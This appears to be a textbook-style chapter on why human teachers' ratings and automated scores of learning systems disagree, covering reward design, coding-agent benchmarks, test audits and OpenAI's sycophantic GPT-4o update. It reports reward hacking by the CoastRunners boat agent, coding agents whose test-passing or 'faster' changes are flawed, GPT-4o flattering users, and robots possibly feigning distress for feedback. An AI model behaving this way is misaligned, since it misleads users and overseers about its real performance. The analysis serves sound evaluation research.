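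| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | none (exit) | 0.20 |

The errors add up to 0.80, so with N = 5, Insight is 0.16. Someone watching the robot take the same route as last time might think it has finished learning, but all five estimates are still rising.

Hilpert and colleagues have tested Insight only in the simulated cleaning task, again with N = 5. It jumped whenever the robot received a reward or a penalty early in training, then faded almost everywhere except around the vases by late in training. This is roughly how a measure of learning should behave. Whether teachers would understand Insight and how a robot should express it are still open questions.

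### When a large error isn't learning

The TD error measures surprise, which can occur without learning. Suppose the exit gives a reward of 2 half the time and 0 otherwise, and the robot has correctly learned that it is worth 1 on average. Each arrival still produces an error of about 1, positive or negative. If the other four errors in the window are zero, Insight is 0.2, which is higher than the 0.16 in the table, where the robot was learning. Insight will stay near 0.2 for as long as the robot keeps visiting the exit.

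The formula also omits the learning rate, which determines how much the robot changes after an error. If someone switched off learning at the start, when every estimate was zero, a route with one patch of dirt and the exit in its last five steps would produce errors of 0.5 and 1. Insight would be 1.5/5 = 0.3 on every run, even though the robot would never improve.

Rare penalties keep the signal high for another reason. Each time the robot makes the same move into the same vase, its estimate shifts a tenth of the way towards −1, so the error shrinks by a tenth. After five collisions, the next one still produces an error of 0.59. A robot that has learned to avoid vases hits them only when it explores, so even five collisions may take a very long time. In the simulation, vases produced by far the highest average Insight. Hilpert and colleagues compare this to trauma and say that the response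 never wears off, but under the update rule it would if the robot hit the same vase often enough.

A signal near zero is also ambiguous. The robot may have mastered the task, or it may never have found any reward, in which case its estimates and errors are all zero. Hilpert and colleagues sensibly suggest combining the signal with what the teacher sees. Once the signal has dropped, more teaching will add little if the robot behaves well, but the robot needs help if it behaves badly.

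Following the errors at one place over repeated visits is more informative. When the reward is fixed and the robot is learning, the error at the exit falls from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81 and so on. With a random reward or with learning switched off, it doesn't fall this way. But falling errors show only that the learner predicts its rewards better, which would also be true of a dog that has learned to pace up and down for praise.

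The signal's size also depends on the task. The robot arm that earned 1,000 points for delivering the box would produce errors hundreds of times larger than the cleaning robot's, so a teacher couldn't compare the two without rescaling. A longer window spreads each error over more steps, so a single error of 1 appears as 0.2 for five steps if N is 5, and as 0.02 for 50 steps if N is 50.

Hilpert and colleagues warn that if a robot expresses the signal as an emotion, people may trust it too much or think it has feelings. They also warn that robots could feign distress to get more feedback.

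### Signs of learning when nothing changes

Teachers may believe that a learner is learning even when its policy never changes. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) proposes comparing when the robot's model changes with when the teacher first sees a sign of a change. A robot's model may never change, or it may change once after the whole lesson, after each episode, or at every step. Some robots combine several of these schedules.

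Perceived and measured learning can differ in either direction. If a robot nods after every demonstration but updates its model only overnight, the teacher may think it has learned from each one and move on too soon. A teacher who watched only the corridor robot's first move would see no sign of learning until after the fourth lesson.

Dallas and colleagues applied their scale to 20 earlier papers. In three of them, the robots learned nothing from the interaction, but their gaze, responsiveness or scripted behaviour made them appear to learn. Teachers exaggerated their movements or changed their timing to help the robots.

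False signs of learning don't always harm the training data. In one of the reviewed studies, a robot either stayed still between demonstrations or moved to a new position. Both versions learned only once, after the teaching was over. People who taught the moving robot may have been wrong about when it learned, but they thought it more important to give varied demonstrations. According to the review, their data were more varied and the robot performed better.

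The review also concludes that teachers waste less effort if feedback arrives when the robot can use it. This is plausible, but it rests on a few studies with different tasks and algorithms. Dallas and colleagues ran no experiment of their own, and none of the 20 papers had a robot that learned purely step by step.

### Choosing a display

The right display depends on why the rating is wrong, so it helps to find the cause first. Only Huang and colleagues directly measured whether a display made teachers' ratings more accurate. The other pairings in this table follow from how each display works.

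| Why the rating is wrong | What to show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration hides the learner's skill | Test runs with exploration switched off | Easy test positions make the learner look too good |
| The learner's estimates improve before its behaviour does | Test runs from several distances, with TD errors as an extra | Noise and rare penalties look like learning |
| The teacher has seen too few situations | A map of successes and failures, or fixed test positions | The simulation may be wrong, and long tests use up teaching time |
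| The teacher doesn't know which rule the learner has picked up | The learner's next move, with its confidence | A guess without confidence looks certain, and people may misread a gaze |
| Good behaviour looks strange | The score, broken down into results such as dirt cleaned and vases broken | Teachers work towards the number even if it leaves out something important |
| Bad behaviour looks good | The result from another angle, or an independent check of it | The new view may have blind spots of its own |

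The table omits uncertainty bars because they don't correct any of these errors. They can help a teacher find situations without feedback, but it would be safer to show them only when the teacher asks where to teach next and hide them while the teacher gives feedback.

No display of the learner will correct a teacher who thinks that firm ground is slippery. That teacher needs to know about the ground.

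If the ratings have to serve as an independent check on the score, some of the teachers should work without a performance display.

Researchers can also use a learner that doesn't improve to test whether a display is misleading. They switch off the learner's updates for a few teachers, without telling them, and leave the display running. If those teachers report more progress than others who teach the same frozen learner without the display, the display is giving them a false impression of learning.

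## Deciding what to believe when rating and score disagree

Even with a good display, the teacher's rating can differ greatly from the score, and someone then has to decide which to act on. The teacher may be wrong, the score may be wrong, or both may be fair measures of different things.

Suppose the cleaning robot scores 80 percent and its teacher rates it at 30. If the teacher mistook exploratory moves for incompetence, the rating is too low. If a sensor records dirt as gone when the robot has only pushed it under a chair, the score is too high. If the robot does clean the room but takes an hour and frightens the cat, both may be fair, because the score measures cleaning and the rating reflects whether anyone would want the robot at home. More than one of these causes can contribute to the same gap.

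### A boat that scored well without racing

The boat that circled for targets comes from the computer game CoastRunners, in which players try to finish a race quickly and ahead of the others. The game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) reports that the agent steering the boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

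More training would not have helped, because circling was the better way to earn this reward. For example, suppose a boat can collect 400 points in a two-minute race, while circling earns 30 points every six seconds, or 600 points in two minutes.

DeepMind (2020) explains the points for targets as reward shaping. Shaping can change which policy is best unless it is potential-based, which means that the added reward has the form

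F = γ × Φ(new situation) − Φ(old situation)

Φ could be the percentage of the course the boat has completed. If γ is 1, moving from 10 to 20 percent earns 10 points and drifting back to 10 percent loses 10, so circling back to the same position earns nothing overall. CoastRunners gave points for each target and never deducted any.

OpenAI suggested that a very small amount of evaluative feedback might have prevented the boat's circling. The post doesn't test this, and people who trained dogs with praise also created a loop that earned net reward. But the boat's fault was easy to see, so a teacher who gave each whole race a low mark would probably have guided it better than the points did.

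### Feedback that beat the written reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents on Atari games and simulated robot tasks without showing them the task's reward. For most tasks, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description and then chose between clips lasting one to two seconds, spending 30 minutes to 5 hours per task. The researchers then measured the agents by the hidden reward.

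In the driving game Enduro, the agent that learned from people did better than a standard algorithm trained on the game's own reward, and about as well as another algorithm, DQN. An agent that drives at random rarely passes another car, so it seldom learns that passing earns reward. People rewarded any progress towards passing, which gave the agent something to learn from much earlier.

Human feedback also worked well for a simulated robot called Ant, which learned significantly better from people's choices between clips than from artificial choices that followed the written reward exactly. The researchers had asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright. The written reward already included a bonus for staying upright, but that bonus was less useful than the human feedback.

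These were the best results. On most of the games, human feedback did about as well as the artificial choices or slightly worse. In Qbert, the agent never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of that game are hard to judge. The human results also come from a single run per task, while the other results are averages of three or five runs. Agents sometimes did slightly better with 1,400 comparisons than with the true reward, but those comparisons were artificial, so that result isn't evidence for human judgement.

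A slow or failed training run is not enough reason to distrust a score. Enduro's reward was hard to learn from, but it was still a good measure of success, since the researchers used it to show that the human-trained agent was better. The points in CoastRunners measured the wrong thing, even though they were easy to learn from.

The same researchers also trained an Enduro agent to drive alongside other cars, using about 1,300 of their own comparisons. It stayed almost exactly level with them for a substantial part of each attempt. A score based on how many cars it passed would make this agent look like a failure, whereas a rating would reflect that it was doing what its teachers had asked.

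### Experts who write the reward

A written reward also depends on human judgement. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, more than half of them PhD students, design a reward in an hour-long session. The agent was on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another, and its goal was to spend as many of its 200 steps as possible without being hungry. It could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and it had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step.

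The experts had to choose four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. A reward of 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise would have been correct, and all the available algorithms could learn from it. Yet 97 percent of the experts wrote something more elaborate, and 53 percent ended up with a reward whose best policy failed at the task for at least some positions of the food and water. One of them submitted these values:

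| Agent's state | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| Neither | 1 |

The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink forever, which earns 0.3 on most steps. Going to the food is risky because the agent may become thirsty on the way, and it loses a full point on every step it spends both hungry and thirsty. If the food is nine steps away, the agent arrives without becoming thirsty only 0.9⁹ = 39 percent of the time.

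Most of the experts (83 percent) judged each state on its own, as this one did, and only 30 percent mentioned how reward adds up over an attempt. The dog trainers made the same mistake when they praised every step on the path. When a teacher and a reward function disagree, the person who wrote the reward may have thought about the task much as the teacher did.

Booth and colleagues also found that experts often discarded a better reward function than the one they submitted. Of the 22 experts who tried several and submitted one that worked at least in the easiest layouts, 15 had earlier tried one that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a lenient test, because a win with a single algorithm was enough to count. The study also used only one task, but that task was very simple, and there are more ways to go wrong in larger ones.

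The researchers could catch these mistakes because they counted the number of steps without hunger, a simple measure of success that was separate from the rewards. Anyone who trains a learner on a complicated reward should keep a similar measure and compare the teacher's rating with it.

### Code that passes its tests

Coding agents, AI systems that write and edit software with little supervision, allow a large-scale comparison between scores and ratings. Automated tests supply the score, and maintainers, the people who look after a software project, supply the rating when they review each proposed change (a pull request) and decide whether to merge it.

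METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried an agent running the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large projects. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), 38 percent of the agent's attempts passed the tests that the original human authors had written. Researchers at METR reviewed 15 of the agent's changes by hand and found none that a maintainer could merge as it stood.

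The disagreement was limited to the 4 of the 15 changes that had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to repair a change that had passed, about a third of the average time the original work took. Passing the tests was therefore a reasonable sign that the agent had done much of the work, though not that it had finished.

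In a larger, later study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 changes by five language models without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written each one. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with automated tests. The maintainers' acceptance rate was 35 percentage points below the test pass rate, or 24 points below after METR adjusted for how often they rejected good human work.

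METR recorded the main reason for each rejection, and the right conclusion depends on that reason. If a maintainer rejects a change because it doesn't solve the problem or breaks other code, the tests probably missed a fault, so the score is wrong. If the maintainer objects to the style or says the change doesn't meet the project's standards, the tests and the maintainer are measuring different things.

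A task from FrontierCode, Cognition's coding benchmark, shows how small such a difference can look. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for one function that prints every warning in a program. The model Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output is identical today, but if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the change.

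That model scored 34.3 percent on the 100 hardest of FrontierCode's 150 tasks, the best result at launch. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition's public leaderboard has since moved to version 2.0, and the newest model METR tested was from 2025, so neither set of figures describes current systems. METR also points out that its agents got one attempt with no feedback, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompting might fix many of the style problems.

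### Tests that are wrong themselves

The tests themselves can be wrong. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark of 731 public tasks that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that are missing from the instructions, so they reject correct programs. Others check so little that incomplete programs pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

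The best models' pass rate on this benchmark had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3 percent must have passed broken tasks equal to at least 10 percent of the whole set. Some of the programs it wrote for those tasks may be good, but the score isn't evidence that they are.

### Work that people accept

A maintainer's acceptance of a change can be just as misleading as a test result. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents wrote to make software faster, and found that 9 of 30 merged changes brought no significant gain or made the software slower. Most of the accompanying tests could not have revealed this, because in 17 of 28 changes they also passed on the old, slow code. The maintainers, who were the teachers here, were wrong about these nine changes, and timing the software before and after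 each one would have shown it.

Rejections are no easier to interpret. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) counted 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents, with merge rates from 43 percent for Copilot to 83 percent for OpenAI Codex. The overall rate works out to 71 percent, but Codex wrote nearly two-thirds of the requests, and the other four agents had a combined rate of only 51 percent. The agents may have worked on different tasks for different projects, so these figures don't rank them by skill.

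Many rejections also have little to do with quality. Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026), in *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, studied 326 fixes that developers had closed without merging. The most common reasons were that the fix failed tests or that another change had already solved the problem, in which case the rejected code may have been excellent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises related work in which reviewers abandoned many requests and closed most rejected ones without commenting on any line of code. A merge decision is therefore a poor rating unless the researcher knows the reason for it.

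### Checks that separate the verdicts

Five checks can show why a rating and a score disagree. The examples use invented numbers for the cleaning robot, which scores 80 percent while its teacher rates it at 30.

| After this check | Rating | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 30 | 80 | −50 |
| Replay the frozen policy | 45 | 82 | −37 |
| Show the full outcome | 50 | 82 | −32 |
| Give the teacher more time and tools | 50 | 82 | −32 |
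| Apply a second, independent score | 50 | 55 | −5 |

The researcher first runs the frozen policy on enough new attempts to give a reliable score, and the teacher watches a random sample of them. The teacher's rating rises by 15 points, so exploration was hiding some of the robot's skill. If the score had fallen sharply, the original score might have been luck or might have come from an earlier version of the policy.

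Next, the teacher sees the full outcome of each attempt, in this case the whole room and a list of what the robot cleaned and broke. A second camera angle would have exposed the robot whose gripper only appeared to hold an object. For a program, the full outcome includes what it does on unusual inputs and whether the rest of the software still works.

Then the teacher gets more time and better tools, such as slow motion. If the rating then moves towards the score, the first rating was probably too hasty. If it doesn't change, the question remains open, because people can make errors even when they work carefully. The raters in Wen and colleagues' study could run their own tests, and they still approved many wrong programs.

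The largest change in the example comes from a second score, which uses a camera to measure the dirt left on the floor. By this score, the room is clean after only 55 percent of attempts. The original score relied on a sensor that counted dirt as gone once the robot had driven over it. If the researcher had stopped after the first check, the teacher would have seemed to be the main problem, even though the teacher's revised rating was nearly right.

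A second score is useful only if it doesn't share the first one's faults. Suppose two sets of tests each let 20 percent of wrong programs pass. If their mistakes are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 percent of wrong programs pass both. If the same person wrote both sets with the same oversight, close to 20 percent could pass both.

### Known-answer checks

The last check measures the teacher directly. A known-answer check is an item with an established correct verdict, mixed in among ordinary ones so that teachers don't treat it differently. If teachers accept 20 of 100 outputs that are known to be wrong, their false approval rate is 20 percent, with a standard error of

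√(0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.04

If teachers accept 20 of 100 wrong outputs, the true acceptance rate is probably between 12 and 28 percent, using a 95 percent interval. With 400 wrong outputs, the margin shrinks from 8 points to 4. Even if teachers accept none of the 100, their true rate could be as high as 3 percent. These margins assume that the verdicts are independent. If ten teachers each judge the same ten outputs, their 100 verdicts may not be independent, because one very convincing output could fool all ten teachers.

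Teachers should judge known-right outputs as well, because someone who rejects everything has a false approval rate of zero. With both rates, the researcher can rearrange the earlier formula for approval to estimate the learner's accuracy. If a is the approval rate for the learner's outputs, t for known-right ones and f for known-wrong ones, then approximately

c = (a − f) / (t − f)

Suppose teachers approve 60 percent of all outputs, including 85 percent of the correct ones and 20 percent of the wrong ones. The estimated accuracy is then (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.85 − 0.20), or about 62 percent. If the true false approval rate is between 12 and 28 percent, the estimate falls between 66 and 56 percent. A score of 62 percent would be consistent with the teachers' ratings. If the score is 40 percent, the teachers' measured error rates don't explain the gap between the score and the estimate, and the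 score needs an audit.

The correction works only if the known-wrong outputs resemble the learner's current mistakes. Training can make wrong answers more convincing, so obvious errors from an earlier version of the learner would make the teachers look more accurate than they are.

A score needs checking too. For each FrontierCode task, the author writes a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution and tries to get it accepted, then writes a valid solution that differs from the standard one and makes sure it passes. Lu and colleagues also run the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where the tests have to fail. This check would have caught the useless tests in the 17 changes that claimed to make software faster.

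### How OpenAI released a flatterer

In April 2025, OpenAI was about to release an update to GPT-4o, a model that people used in ChatGPT, and had to decide whether to trust encouraging measurements or a few uneasy testers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew beforehand. Sycophancy means telling people what they want to hear.

| Evidence before release | What it indicated | Weakness |
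|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations, fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and so on | Generally good results | None of the release tests tracked sycophancy |
| An A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it | The test lacked the right signals to reveal sycophancy |
| Expert testers, who spent time talking to the model | Some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off | They did not identify sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style |

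OpenAI relied on the evaluations and user feedback, and released the update on 24 and 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

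The users' approval was probably not independent support for the update, because OpenAI had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, and its A/B tests also counted such votes. A model that had learned to please voters would do well with more voters. OpenAI's early assessment is that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, but it gives no measurements.

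Users also give a thumbs-up after a single answer. If the model encourages someone to quit a job, the person may approve of the answer today and regret it next month. The test was too short to show those users the full outcome.

After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat faults in behaviour as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its evaluations and, in some cases, let volunteers try a model before launch. Its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had also announced changes to training and to the model's instructions. Neither post contains evidence of how well these promised changes worked.

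A tester's hunch should not always override the numbers. OpenAI mentions this hunch because it turned out to be right, and does not report how often testers felt uneasy about an update that was fine. Suppose 5 percent of updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of those but also about 30 percent of the sound ones. Then only about one in eight of the updates that worry them would be faulty (0.04/(0.04 + 0.285)).

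A one-in-eight chance of a serious fault justifies a few days of testing. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so it could have turned the testers' unease into a specific measurement. For example, researchers could have run test conversations in which users stated false beliefs, and counted how often the old and new models agreed.

### Expert raters and AI assistance

Experts can help when ordinary teachers and the score disagree, but their verdicts also need checking. METR asked project maintainers to review 47 changes by human developers that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68 percent. They were reviewing work on old problems without the projects' usual automated checks, and standards may have changed since. A researcher who trusted every rejection would have counted about a third of this merged work as bad.

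METR corrected for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 68 percent, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34 percent of the time got an adjusted rate of 50 percent. This is the formula for c with the false approval rate assumed to be zero. The assumption seems reasonable, because when the maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, METR found valid ones for only 1 of 27 problems. The 68 percent is less certain. It is based on 47 changes, so its margin of error is about 13 points, which would put that model's adjusted rate anywhere from 42 to 62 percent. METR left this uncertainty out of its intervals.

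The maintainers agreed more closely with the earlier decisions when they could give a graded answer. On average, they rated the human changes as 90 percent of the way to being ready to merge, and about 85 percent of these changes were rated at least 80 percent ready. Much of the inconsistency therefore came from the final yes-or-no choice. When METR counted any change rated above 80 percent as a pass, the models still scored about half as well as they did on the tests, so noisy yes-or-no decisions can't explain the whole gap.

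AI systems can help experts look for faults, as they did in OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each one by running tests and reading the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own opinion before they saw the AI system's analysis, which reduces the risk that they adopt its conclusions uncritically.

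The review with AI agents classified 200 tasks as broken, while the engineers classified 249. They differed most over tests that check too little. The engineers named this as the most common fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark, and the assisted review did so in 4.1 percent. OpenAI concludes that the assisted review was conservative. That is plausible, but no one had established the right verdict for each task, so the engineers may also have been too strict. Both groups looked only at tasks that the filter had flagged, so both totals omit any fault it missed.

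The audit is good evidence that AI agents can find many of the faults that experts find. It doesn't show that AI assistance makes an expert more accurate, because the engineers had access to the AI analysis and no comparison group worked without it. A fair test would give the analysis to only some of the experts and include items with known answers for both groups. For the experts who get the analysis, it should be confident but wrong on some of those items, since an assistant that fails in the same way as the learner could make the experts less accurate.

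FrontierCode instead had expert maintainers write down their standards in advance, and they spent more than 40 hours on each task. Language models then apply the standards that ordinary tests can't cover. This should make the verdicts more consistent. Cognition's announcement claims an 81 percent reduction in errors, but describes it in one place as fewer wrong solutions accepted than on SWE-Bench Pro, and in another as fewer errors of both kinds than on other leading benchmarks. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so an independent check of its grading would be more convincing.

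### From the pattern to the action

| Pattern of disagreement | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The rating is low but rises when the teacher watches the frozen policy | Exploration hid the learner's skill | Keep the score and collect ratings on the frozen policy |
| The score is high, but the learner repeats one profitable trick and never finishes the task | The reward leaves out the real goal | Stop training on this reward, and measure completed tasks separately |
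| The rating is high but falls when the teacher sees another angle or gets more time | The behaviour only looked good | Discard the earlier ratings and show the full outcome from now on |
| The rating is high, the score is low, and teachers do well on known-answer checks | The tests reject valid work | Audit a sample of the failures by hand |
| The rating is high, and teachers accept many known-wrong outputs | Teachers can't recognise the learner's mistakes | Correct the approval rate, and don't train on these approvals until the teachers can check the work |
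| The work passes its tests, but experts reject it for style or upkeep | The tests and the experts measure different things | Report both results, and use the one that matches how people will use the work |
| Experts accept the work, but a direct measurement finds no benefit | Nobody checked the claim | Repeat the measurement before and after the change |
| Experts reject much of the work that others have already accepted | The yes-or-no verdicts are noisy or the standards have changed | Ask for graded ratings and adjust for the rejection rate on known-good work |
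| Users and scores are favourable, but a few experts are uneasy | The measurements may share a blind spot | Turn the worry into a specific test and run it before release |
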